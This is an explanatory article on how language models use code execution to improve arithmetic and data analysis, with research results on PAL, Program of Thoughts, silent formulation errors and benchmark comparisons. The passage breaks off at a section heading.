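# Code execution as a check on language model arithmetic and data analysis

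## How a language model hands a calculation to a program

A large language model answers a question by generating text piece by piece, where each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. Products built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain mathematics well and still add two long numbers incorrectly. Since 2022, researchers and companies have increasingly had the model write a short program, usually in Python, and let an interpreter do the calculation. An interpreter is software that runs a program and returns its output.

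An interpreter adds whole numbers correctly every time, but the model still writes the program, and a program based on a misreading of the question runs as smoothly as a correct one. It therefore matters where the remaining mistakes occur, as well as how many fewer there are. Running code may make mistakes easier to find, or it may only move them into programs that return a wrong number without any sign of trouble.

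### Why long sums come out wrong

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or short runs of digits. It writes them from left to right, but people usually learn to add on paper from right to left. To add 147 and 255, they start with the units, where 7 + 5 = 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. The tens come to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1 again. The hundreds come to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which makes the answer 402. A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the 4 first, and whether that digit should be a 3 or a 4 depends on a carry that starts in the units.

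Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, examined how small open models handle carries in addition. They trained simple classifiers to read the digits of the answer from a model's internal state as it wrote the first digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write numbers one digit at a time, the classifiers recovered the hundreds digit with high accuracy but the units digit less than 24% of the time. The models behave as if they look only one column ahead. That is enough for 147 + 293, because the tens make 13 or 14 and carry 1 either way. For 147 + 255, the tens make 9 or 10 depending on the units, so a model that looks only one column ahead has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

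Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a rule of this kind would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. But they count all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 occurs one time in ten, which lowers the figure to 95%. Mistral and Gemma scored between 94.6% and 98.0%, so their results still fit the explanation. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3 and nine of the 37 possible column sums become ambiguous, so the rule fails more often.

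Larger models begin to make errors at greater lengths. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models of 2025 to add two random numbers of equal length, from one digit to a hundred, and give only the answer. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell significantly as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Two types of error account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the digits of the two numbers, as a person does on paper by skipping a column. In the other, it carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10.

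The misalignment seems related to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and it adds more accurately when the length is a multiple of three, so that no digits are left over. But models that process digits one at a time misaligned them more often overall, so the grouping cannot be the whole cause.

Carrying errors seem more independent of one another. If a model errs with probability *p* at each borderline column, and a sum has *n* such columns, it gets them all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2% and there are fifteen borderline columns, a typical count for numbers of about 75 digits, the chance of a correct answer is 74%, and it falls as the numbers get longer. Bie and colleagues found that this formula fits some models closely and others only roughly.

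### What writing out the steps changes

Writing down intermediate results helps a language model calculate, just as it helps people who cannot do a sum in their heads. This technique is called chain of thought, after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The user puts a few solved problems with their working into the prompt, and the model imitates them, writing its own working before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so the model no longer has to produce the result directly from the question.

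*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on whether it is trained to write out its solutions. The paper introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems written by people, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. It became one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field, a benchmark being a fixed set of problems with known answers. One of the OpenAI team's models got the right final answer on 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write full solutions, and on 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. That is a fall of 15.4 percentage points, or 75% in relative terms, so a reader has to check which of the two a claim reports.

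Accuracy in this sense does not measure how the model reached its answer. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. This seems to be rare on problems that ask for a number without listing choices. Of 50 correct answers in the chain-of-thought paper, one rested on wrong reasoning.

Chain of thought helps a model plan by breaking a problem into smaller calculations, but the model still has to predict the result of each one. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists three tasks for which prediction works poorly: arithmetic with large numbers, equations that need a method of solution, and procedures that repeat many times. As an example of the third, the paper calculates that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right.

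Changing only the numbers in a problem shows that a language model can plan a calculation correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) put a much larger number into each of a set of GSM8K problems and compared the model's written working before and after. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, the working was nearly identical. One problem was to find the price of a $140 bag after a 5% discount, and the model correctly took 95% of the price and got $133. When the price was changed to $3,921,772.0722, it again took 95%, but its answer was almost $5,000 too high.

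The same paper contains a different kind of failure, in a problem about a bakery. The bakers make 200 loaves, sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and get 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves are left. The model's written solution adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then subtracts 132 and 6 from 200 and answers 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the returned loaves should be added, which gives 200 − 132 + 6 = 74.

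### A calculator inside a written solution

The most limited way to use outside software is to have it do only the arithmetic and leave the rest of the written solution to the model. Gao and colleagues cite early work from 2019 in which a model produced arithmetic operations for questions about a text. In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues built a calculator into their models. They marked the calculations in the training solutions with double angle brackets so that the model would learn to write these marks itself. When it did, the calculator evaluated the expression, and the result replaced the number the model would have written.

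In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The model writes that multiplying 4 by 2 gives the number of dozens, multiplying that by 12 gives the number of cookies, and dividing by 16 gives each person's share. The calculator supplies the results, 8, 96 and 6. The model chooses the operations, their order and the numbers that go into them.

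Other groups applied a calculator to chains of thought after a model had written them. Chen and colleagues found that this helped only mildly, which they attributed to the correction being too rigid to catch every miscalculation. Such a calculator also can't repeat a procedure fifty times or solve for an unknown. It would not have corrected the bakery answer either, because the arithmetic, 200 − 132 − 6 = 62, was already right.

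### One program, run once at the end

In November 2022 two groups, working separately, went further and had the model write its entire working as a program. Gao's group called the method PAL, for program-aided language models, and Chen's group called it Program of Thoughts. Gao and colleagues report that the developers of Google's model PaLM had already tried Python programs on GSM8K and got lower accuracy than with chain of thought. The two groups mostly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, and both reported higher accuracy than with chain of thought on the same model.

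The procedure in PAL is short. The prompt contains a few example problems, each followed by a program that solves it. The examples leave out the final answers, because producing an answer is no longer the model's job. The new problem comes last, and the model continues with a program of its own. Separate software passes that program to a Python interpreter, which runs it once, and whatever comes out is the answer. For the bakery, a program along the lines of the one in the paper reads:

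```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
print(left)
```

The model wrote every line of the listing. It picked four numbers out of the story, named each one, and put a plus sign in front of the returned loaves. The interpreter did the arithmetic in the fifth line, 200 − 93 − 39 + 6, and printed the result, 74.

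The bakery problem is therefore a slightly awkward example of the method's benefit, because the written solution had no arithmetic mistake for an interpreter to prevent. The error was in the sign, which the model chooses in both versions. If the model had typed a minus sign in the program, Python would have printed 62 without a warning. The program does make the sign easier to find by putting it on its own line, next to a variable called `returned`, where a reader who knows a little Python can question it.

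Python would treat `returned` and `x` alike, but Gao and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell when they replaced meaningful variable names with arbitrary ones. They argue that meaningful names keep the code tied to the things in the question. Similarly, Chen and colleagues argue that a model does badly when asked for one dense formula and better when it builds the formula up over several lines with named quantities.

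Programs can also do calculations that a string of sums cannot. In one of Chen's examples, finding an interest rate means solving a cubic equation. The model names the unknown, writes down how the amounts depend on it, and calls SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to find the value. For a procedure that repeats fifty times, the model writes a loop of a few lines, and the interpreter runs it without the accumulated errors that ruin the result when the model writes out every step.

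Handing the whole solution to a program can cause two problems. When Chen and colleagues gave the model only an instruction and no example programs, it sometimes reasoned in comments, the lines of a program that an interpreter ignores. To discourage this, they made the model less likely to produce the character that starts a comment. The output of a program is also sometimes not yet an answer. In one problem, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the question offers a choice of clock times. The program returns 2.05, which still has to be converted to 1:03 p.m. For problems of this type, Chen's group passed the program's result back to the model and let it finish in words.

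### Code that is run, read and revised

That last step, though small in 2022, leads to the arrangement now in everyday use. Gao and colleagues also noted that one could run a program in parts and feed each result back to the model before it wrote the next part, but they kept to a single run for simplicity. Once results go back to the model, the process becomes a loop. The model writes code and the interpreter runs it. The output, or the error message if the code crashed, is added to the text the model reads. The model then continues with more code or an answer.

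OpenAI made this loop widely available in 2023 as ChatGPT Code Interpreter, a mode in which the model writes Python and runs it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. The programmer Simon Willison, who has followed the feature on his blog, was using it daily that June and described it as newly released on 10 July. OpenAI called it Advanced Data Analysis for a while, and many people used it to upload a file and ask questions about the contents. The general term for such a feature is a code interpreter. It is easy to confuse with the interpreter inside it, but it includes the model's part of the loop as well as the software that runs the code.

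Better models made this loop more effective. In March 2025 Willison noted that Code Interpreter had become available with o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The model could write code, test it, and revise it until something worked. Anthropic gave Claude a tool for running JavaScript in 2024 and one for Python in 2025. By 2026 ChatGPT could also install additional software in its sandbox and download files. Researchers use the term "tool-integrated reasoning" when a model has learned in training to alternate between reasoning in words and running code.

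The bakery sum doesn't need the loop, since a single run settles it. The loop is useful when the model cannot know in advance what it will find. Suppose someone uploads a table of sales and asks for the average price, and the model's first program looks for a column called "price" that the file labels "unit_cost". With only a single run, the program would crash and give no answer, but in the loop the model can read the error message, list the column names and try again. The model must again decide whether "unit_cost" is the column the person meant, and the interpreter cannot check that choice.

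The loop also leaves more to the model than PAL did. In PAL, every problem went through Python, and the printed result was the answer. A model with a code interpreter typically chooses whether to run code and writes the final reply itself after receiving any output. In Bie and colleagues' addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution switched on did far better than the models without a tool, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from cases where it had not used the tool or had copied the tool's result incorrectly.

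## What running the program can and cannot guarantee

To answer a word problem, a model has to turn the question into a calculation, and then either the model or an interpreter has to carry the calculation out. The chance of a right answer is therefore roughly the product of two chances:

P(right answer) = P(formulation right) × P(computation right, given that formulation)

Suppose a model sets up 80% of a group of problems correctly and gets the arithmetic right in 70% of those. It then answers 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the problems correctly. If an interpreter does the arithmetic, the second factor rises almost to 1 and the score to almost 80%. The score can't rise any further, because running a program does not change what the program calculates. This calculation is approximate, since a wrong setup sometimes gives the right number by luck, as when someone adds 2 and 2 instead of multiplying them.

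The second factor depends on the formulation because some plans need far more computation than others. The example from Chen and colleagues has fifty additions, each with a 90% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the factor is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Even at 99% per addition, it is only about 61%. Running the additions as a loop in an interpreter brings the factor close to 1, but the model can still write the loop incorrectly, for example so that it runs 49 times instead of 50.

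### Measuring the two factors separately

A model that writes and runs code differs from one that reasons in words in both the form of its working and the way the result is computed. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of these two differences by adding a condition in which the model writes a program and then works out its output without running it. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, attempted 40 kinds of task with definite answers, such as arithmetic, sorting and graph problems. They got 17.21% right when reasoning in words and 17.37% right when working through their own code. Accuracy rose to 48.84% when Python ran the same code.

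Writing the solution as code therefore made almost no difference in this experiment unless an interpreter ran it. The models could correctly work out by themselves only about a third of the programs that gave the right answer in Python. Even with Python doing the computing, about half of all the answers were wrong, and those errors must have come from the programs. In 1.61% of cases, the model got the right answer from its own code and Python did not, presumably because the model skipped over a mistake that Python executed as written.

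The second factor is sometimes higher. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on predicting the output of 427 pieces of code, and the models were right 85–98% of the time. An interpreter can improve accuracy much less when a capable model is doing a short calculation. In that study, giving the models a tool corrected 58% of their computation failures.

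In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured formulation and computation separately. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test computation, they asked for the value of 12 × (50/60). To test formulation, they replaced the numbers with letters and asked for an expression, *x* × (*y*/60). Small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, answering without written working, were better at producing the expression than at calculating its value.

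Chain of thought raised the models' accuracy on computation by an average of 58.7 percentage points, but on the expressions with letters by only 6.7. When the problem had ordinary numbers and the models had to give the expression without its value, the gain was 17.6 points. Chain of thought therefore mostly improves computation, as an interpreter does, so an interpreter adds less to a model that already writes out its steps than to one that answers immediately.

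Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two stages inside Llama-3 8B as it answered simple problems in one step. The choice of operation appeared in the middle layers and the answer a few layers later. When they copied the internal state for a subtraction problem into the model while it was processing 5 + 3, its answer changed from 8 to 2. This result supports treating formulation and computation as separate steps, at least for problems with one or two operations.

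### Solutions too long to write out

Tools also let a model carry out plans that would otherwise be impractical. To check every number up to ten million without a tool, a model would have to write down each check, but with Python it needs only a few lines of code. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives a formal argument that tools let a model reach solutions it could not practically write out.

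The first theorem compares a model that produces only text with the same model connected to a tool that always returns the same output for the same input. The task requires the output of a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns each input a random string of *m* bits and never changes it. The model with the tool can look the string up, but the text-only model has to guess, with a 2<sup>−*m*</sup> chance of success, which for 256 bits is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. A long enough string makes that chance smaller than any practical minimum one chooses.

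A random oracle is convenient for the proof because nobody can calculate its output. Most real functions come with a procedure that a model could in principle follow in words. The second theorem covers these functions by setting a token budget for the prompt, the model's text and everything that passes to and from the tool. The code for a loop stays about the same length however many times it runs, while a written account grows with every repetition, so for a large enough problem only the program fits the budget. Lin and Xu limited responses in their experiments to 16,384 tokens, which is enough for a model to write out about 1,600 checks at ten tokens each.

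The argument depends on assumptions about data and running time. A program stays short only if its data come from somewhere else. One line of Python can solve a system of a thousand equations, but typing in the million coefficients would use up the budget, so they have to come from a file or a rule. The budget also ignores running time, so a program that would take a century still counts as feasible.

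More important for the two-factor formula, a strategy counts as feasible if the model has any chance above zero of producing it. A model could meet that condition and still choose the wrong program nearly every time. The theorems therefore show that a tool makes additional correct formulations practical, but not how often a model finds one.

Under both theorems, the model with the tool can also do everything the text-only model could, since it can always leave the tool unused. A model trained to use tools may not keep all of those abilities. On 512 hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, Lin and Xu found that 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the model without it.

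### Errors in the formulation and errors that stop the program

A formulation error occurs when the program computes correctly but answers a different question from the one asked. One example in Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, concerns two people who shingle houses. Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time, Rob takes 2 hours, and the question asks for Royce's time in minutes. The calculation needs two lines:

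```python
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
```

Python gives 280, which is correct. If the model had copied the 2 from the question and written `minutes_rob = 2`, the result would have been 44. This is a value-grounding error, a formulation error in which a variable gets the wrong number from the text or table. If the model had converted the hours correctly but subtracted the 40 minutes, the result would have been 200. Chen and colleagues call this a logic error, and they found value-grounding errors more common than logic errors in the failures they examined.

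Both wrong versions run normally and print a believable number of minutes. A plausible but wrong result with no sign of failure is called a silent error. A loud error produces a visible sign, such as a crash, an error message or a missing file. For example, if the model misspells `minutes_rob` in the second line, Python stops and names the variable it could not find.

Running code in an interpreter can indirectly improve the formulation, because an error message gives the model a chance to correct the program. This helps only when the mistake triggers an error. A repair can also turn a visible error into a silent one. Suppose a column of numbers contains a dash where a value is missing, and the program crashes when it tries to add the dash. The model could replace the dash with 0, and the program would then run but treat the missing value as zero.

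### Three meanings of "checkable"

People often call executed code "checkable", which can mean that the answer follows from the program, that anyone can rerun the program, or that someone can tell whether the program answers the question. Running the code helps much more with some of these than with others.

Lyu and colleagues designed their method so that the answer follows from the program. With ordinary chain of thought, the final answer may not follow from the working above it. In one of their examples, John has 13 Lego sets and sells some for $15 each to buy eight video games at $20 each. He has $5 left, and the question is how many sets he still has. The model's working arrives at $200, and the next sentence gives the answer as 0. The correct answer is 2, because the games and the leftover $5 add up to $165, which means he sold 11 sets.

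In their method, the model translates the question into a mixture of comments and code, and an interpreter or another deterministic solver produces the answer from the code. The answer therefore always follows from the working, which it did not in John's case. If the model had written its faulty steps as a program, the result would have been 200, and a reader could have traced that number to the line that produced it. This guarantee covers the interpreter's output, but not a final reply that the model writes itself.

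The guarantee also doesn't cover how the model arrived at the program. Lyu and colleagues call that stage "still opaque" and say their method can still give wrong answers. It can even give a right answer for a bad reason. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its working included the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Human raters in the study judged the working behind correct answers to be fully correct more than 90% of the time for mathematical word problems, and 66.7% of the time for a set of yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time.

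A reader can usually rerun a program easily and should get the same answer, as long as they have the same code, data and software versions and the program uses a fixed seed for any random choices. This is an advantage over written working, which a reader has to recalculate by hand. If the reader asks the model again instead of rerunning the program, the model may write a different program.

The interpreter cannot check whether the program answers the person's question, because it receives only the program. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a solver, describes the same limitation, saying the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Similarly, in formal mathematics, software can verify every step of a proof written in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, but someone first has to translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical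 language. Because the compiler cannot check whether that translation is correct, as *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out, it would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Running the program ensures that the answer is what the code computes, and it makes the calculation easy to repeat. It does not establish that the program answers the question. A short program with clear names gives a person something definite to inspect, but that inspection may not reveal a mistake that lies outside the code.

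### A missing reading stored as zero

Suppose a sensor should take four readings. The first three are 10, 12 and 14, but the fourth fails, and the software that saves the file writes 0 in its place. Someone uploads the file and asks for the average reading. The model loads the four numbers into a list called `readings` and writes:

```python
mean = sum(readings) / len(readings)
print(mean)
```

The program prints 9.0 because it divides the sum, 10 + 12 + 14 + 0 = 36, by the four entries in the list. The mean of the three real readings is 36 ÷ 3 = 12. This is a silent value-grounding error, although the incorrect 0 was in the file before the model read it.

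Rerunning the program gives 9 again. Reading the code doesn't help either, since adding the values and dividing by their number is the right way to compute a mean. A second programmer who wrote the program in another language would probably get 9 too. These checks all test the calculation, which is correct.

Asking the model for many programs and taking the most common answer has the same weakness. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for long problems, distinguishes random errors, which vary between attempts, from systematic errors, which the attempts share. More attempts can reduce the random variation but leave a shared error unchanged. If every program reads the 0 as a measurement, they will all return 9, and their agreement may make the wrong answer look more reliable.

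Someone looking at the data would find the problem quickly, because a 0 stands out beside 10, 12 and 14. In a file of forty thousand readings it would be hard to spot by scrolling, but a program could print the smallest value or count the zeros if the model or the user thought to ask for that. They would also need to know what the sensor measures. A temperature of 0°C may be a real reading on a winter night, but an adult's weight of 0 kg can't be, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

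The error can also grow in later steps. Cai and colleagues sketch this with an equation in which the error after each step is the previous error multiplied by some factor, plus any new error from that step. They present it as a way of thinking about long problems, not a measured law, but it fits the example well. If the readings are litres of water per day and the next line multiplies the mean by 365 to estimate a year's use, the error of 3 litres becomes 1,095. The interpreter adds no new arithmetic error at that step, but correctly multiplying a wrong mean still enlarges the existing error.

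### Limits of exact computation

The second factor in the formula is close to 1 but not equal to it, partly because computers do not calculate exactly with every kind of number. Python stores ordinary decimals in binary with a limited number of digits, so many of them, including 0.1, cannot be stored exactly, and 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The error is harmless in most sums, but a test of whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 returns False.

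Rounding matters more when a program combines very large and very small numbers. In Python, adding 1 to the decimal number 10,000,000,000,000,000.0 and then subtracting the large number gives 0 instead of 1. School problems rarely involve such combinations, and benchmark scoring usually hides small differences. For example, on several of their tests, Chen and colleagues rounded the predicted numbers before comparing them with the reference answers.

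Problems in data analysis are more likely to come from the defaults of software libraries, which determine what a function does when the program doesn't specify. If the fourth reading is a blank cell instead of a 0, pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, normally marks it as missing and leaves it out of the mean, which gives 12. The ordinary mean function in NumPy, a library for numerical work, returns "nan" ("not a number") if the data include the same missing-value marker. The pandas result is more convenient, but NumPy's makes the missing value obvious.

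The way a table marks missing values can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues filled every empty cell with a dash before giving a table to the model, so that the gaps stayed visible in the text. Python also can't add a dash to a number, so a program that copied the dash into a sum would stop with an error.

No default for handling blanks is right for every file. In the sensor's file, a blank means that nobody knows the value, so leaving it out is sensible. In a shop's record of daily sales, a blank may mean that the shop sold nothing that day. If so, the correct daily average for sales of 10, 12 and 14 and one blank would be 9, but pandas would return 12 without a warning.

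## Prompting experiments: the same model with and without an interpreter

The papers that introduced PAL and Program of Thoughts in November 2022 compared these methods with chain of thought on thousands of problems. The researchers gave the same model example solutions written in words for one condition and example programs for the other. Because the model was the same, a difference in accuracy should come from the form of the solution, the interpreter, or both.

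Newer models have long overtaken the ones in these experiments, so the scores are outdated. But the researchers also changed one part of the method at a time to find out what caused the gain, and those smaller tests are still useful.

### School mathematics and company accounts

Gao and colleagues used Codex for both chain of thought and PAL, with the same example problems, but rewrote the solutions as programs for PAL. On the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, accuracy rose from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0% with PAL. They ran each method with three different orders of the examples, and the results varied by only about a point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On six other sets of school problems, PAL gained 2.7 to 7.0 points.

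GSM8K requires little difficult arithmetic, which may explain why the gain was only 6.4 points. Half of its numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8, which a model can usually multiply without running code. Gao and colleagues therefore made a second version, GSM-Hard, in which they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Accuracy on this version fell to 23.1% with chain of thought and 61.2% with PAL. The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures, 20.1% and 61.5%, which would make the gap 41 points instead of 38. In a test that also put large numbers into the example solutions, chain of thought improved only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

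Large numbers also occur naturally in company accounts. Chen and colleagues tested Program of Thoughts on three sets of financial questions, which require the model to find figures in a table and the surrounding text before calculating. FinQA and TAT-QA ask single questions, and ConvFinQA asks them as part of a conversation. With the same model, the gain from Program of Thoughts was 2.8 times as large on FinQA as on GSM8K, and 2.2 times as large on ConvFinQA. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to miscalculations with large numbers, often in the millions.

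| Source | Model | Test set | Chain of thought (%) | Program run in Python (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | 6.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Codex | GSM-Hard | 23.1 | 61.2 | 38.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | GSM8K | 63.1 | 71.6 | 8.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | FinQA | 40.4 | 64.5 | 24.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Codex | ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 64.6 | 19.0 |
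| Chen and colleagues | Codex | TAT-QA | 61.4 | 69.0 | 7.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | GSM8K | 92.0 | 97.2 | 5.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | SVAMP | 97.0 | 97.4 | 0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | AQuA | 72.4 | 84.4 | 12.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | FinQA | 58.2 | 74.0 | 15.8 |

The scoring on FinQA favoured chain of thought. Chen and colleagues accepted a chain-of-thought answer if it was within 0.1% of the correct one, because they did not expect a model to get every digit of a long number right. For example, 1,000,500 would have counted as correct if the correct answer was 1,000,000. Codex still scored 24 points lower with chain of thought than when it wrote programs.

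GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made far fewer errors in both conditions. Its 97.2% on GSM8K is close to the highest score the benchmark allows, since some of the reference answers are wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 of the test problems. The search covered only problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the reference answer, so it would have missed any mistake that o3 shared.

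The choice of examples adds some uncertainty to all these comparisons. For PAL, Gao and colleagues took their example problems from earlier work on chain of thought where they could. For Program of Thoughts, Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples for a test set and kept the four to eight that did best on a small validation set. The two methods are almost the same and used the same model, and they scored within a point of each other on GSM8K and GSM-Hard. On SVAMP, a set of short one- or two-operation problems, PAL scored 79.4% and Program of Thoughts 85.2%. This difference of about six points from the prompt alone is about as large as PAL's gain on GSM8K, so the small gains in the table are less reliable than the gains on FinQA and GSM-Hard.

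### Where Python added little

One SVAMP problem is to find the price of a $76 pack of DVDs after a $25 discount. GPT-4 rarely gets 76 − 25 wrong, so Python had almost nothing to correct. Using Python raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or four more correct answers in a thousand.

AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, is harder, and Chen and colleagues sorted its questions by type. Programs helped Codex most on equations, procedures that repeat many times, and symbolic and counting problems. The two methods did about equally well on arithmetic, probability and geometry. The answer choices may help explain the surprising result on arithmetic, since a model that makes a small slip can still pick the nearest option. The test also has only 253 questions in eight categories, or about 32 in each, so a difference of ten points in one category could easily be due to chance.

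With a stronger model, programs could even lower the score. *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists GSM8K results from earlier papers, in which ChatGPT scored 80.8% in words and 78.6% with PAL. GPT-4 scored 92.0% in words and 92.9% with code, a much smaller gain than the 5.2 points Chen and colleagues found, although its gain on the competition problems in MATH was far larger. The earlier papers differ in their prompts and sometimes in the version of the model, so a two-point drop is weak evidence of harm. It does suggest that by 2023 the best models made so few mistakes on small numbers that the test setup could matter as much as the interpreter.

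Majority voting also narrowed the gap. When Gao and colleagues sampled 40 solutions per GSM8K problem and took the most common answer, PAL reached 80.4% and chain of thought 78.0%, reducing the difference from 6.4 points to 2.4. A slip in one attempt rarely recurs in the others, so the vote removes it. On FinQA, the same procedure raised chain of thought only from 40.4% to 44.4%, compared with 68.1% for programs. This is probably because most attempts contain a slip when the numbers are in the millions, so the wrong answers vary and the right one gets too few votes.

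Outside mathematics, the results conflict. Gao and colleagues found large gains on several tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of problem that were hard for language models. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 93.3% on questions about a small table of penguins, and from 64.8% to 76.2% on questions about dates. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, ran a similar comparison with text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model. Accuracy on the penguin questions rose from 82% to 88%, but accuracy on the date questions fell from 84% with reasoning in words to 59% with Python.

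The prompts explain at least part of this. Li and colleagues wanted the model to write code even for steps that Python cannot carry out, such as deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic, and then let the model fill in those steps itself. When only Python was available, a program with such steps counted as a failure. Python alone scored 18% on the tasks that depend mostly on language, compared with 74% for chain of thought. On the algorithmic tasks, Python alone scored 80% and chain of thought 71%. On one of these, nested sums such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), the scores were 100% and 48%.

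Li and colleagues also told two chat models to write Python if it would help, and returned the result to them. Across the whole collection, GPT-3.5 scored 56% with or without Python, and GPT-4 rose from 78% to 82%. These averages hide the large gains on calculation because most of the questions involve little calculation.

### Changing one part at a time

To separate the effect of writing code from the effect of running it, Gao and colleagues added the final answers to the example programs, so that Codex wrote a program and then stated the result itself. Codex solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the programs and 19.7% when Codex answered without any working.

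This test is a little unfair to the version without Python. In chain of thought, the model writes down each intermediate result and can use it in the next step, but here Codex had to go straight from the finished program to the answer. Li and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 with and without intermediate values. When the model worked out the program's result itself, it scored 22% if it gave only the final answer and 45% if it wrote out the value of each variable after every line. It scored 63% with chain of thought and 71% when Python ran the code. Even with the intermediate values, the model did worse in code than in words, but running the code in Python more than made up for the loss. Tong and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found no such loss, but they too found that code helped only when Python ran it.

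Adding a calculator is the opposite test, because it corrects only the arithmetic and leaves the solution in words. Chen and colleagues report that a calculator raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 65.4% for Codex, from 46.9% to 49.6% for GPT-3 and from 56.9% to 58.6% for PaLM. Codex's 2.3-point gain was about a quarter of the 8.5 points it gained by writing programs. On AQuA, the calculator did not change any of the three models' scores, while writing programs raised Codex's score by 8.8 points. This fits the breakdown by question type, since a calculator cannot solve an equation for an unknown or repeat a procedure.

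Other experiments kept the interpreter and changed how the model wrote its programs. In one of the examples from Gao and colleagues, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The usual PAL program calls the quantities `money_initial`, `bagels` and `bagel_cost`. The altered version reads:

```python
a = 23
b = 5
c = 3
d = b * c
e = a - d
print(e)
```

Python prints 8 for either version. But when all the example programs used single letters as variable names, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain of thought reached in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each letter raised it to 69.0%. Chen and colleagues found a similar drop on GSM8K, from 71.6% to 60.2%, but a drop of only 1.4 points on SVAMP, where problems have fewer quantities to confuse.

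Compressing the program into a single formula reduced accuracy more, to 47.8% on GSM8K in the experiment by Gao and colleagues and 45.8% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Python evaluates `23 - 5 * 3` as reliably as the six lines above, so the extra errors must be in the formulas. The way the model lays out the program therefore changes the first factor in the two-factor formula. Clear names and separate steps help the model and also make its work easier for a person to check.

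The gains from an interpreter depend on the model being able to write working programs. Gao and colleagues compared three generations of OpenAI's text models on GSM8K. The oldest, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with chain of thought and only 8.6% with PAL. Text-davinci-002 did better with PAL, scoring 65.8% against 46.9% with chain of thought, as did text-davinci-003, with 69.8% against 65.3%. Chen and colleagues got between 8.2% and 12.7% from four smaller open models that wrote programs, even though three of them came from model families built for code.

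In *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models of several sizes on programs of low, medium or high complexity and tested them on school problems. Training on programs of medium complexity gave the best results, and training on very complex ones could make the models worse. The difference between complexity levels almost disappeared for the largest model, which had 65 billion parameters.

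### How often Codex computed correctly

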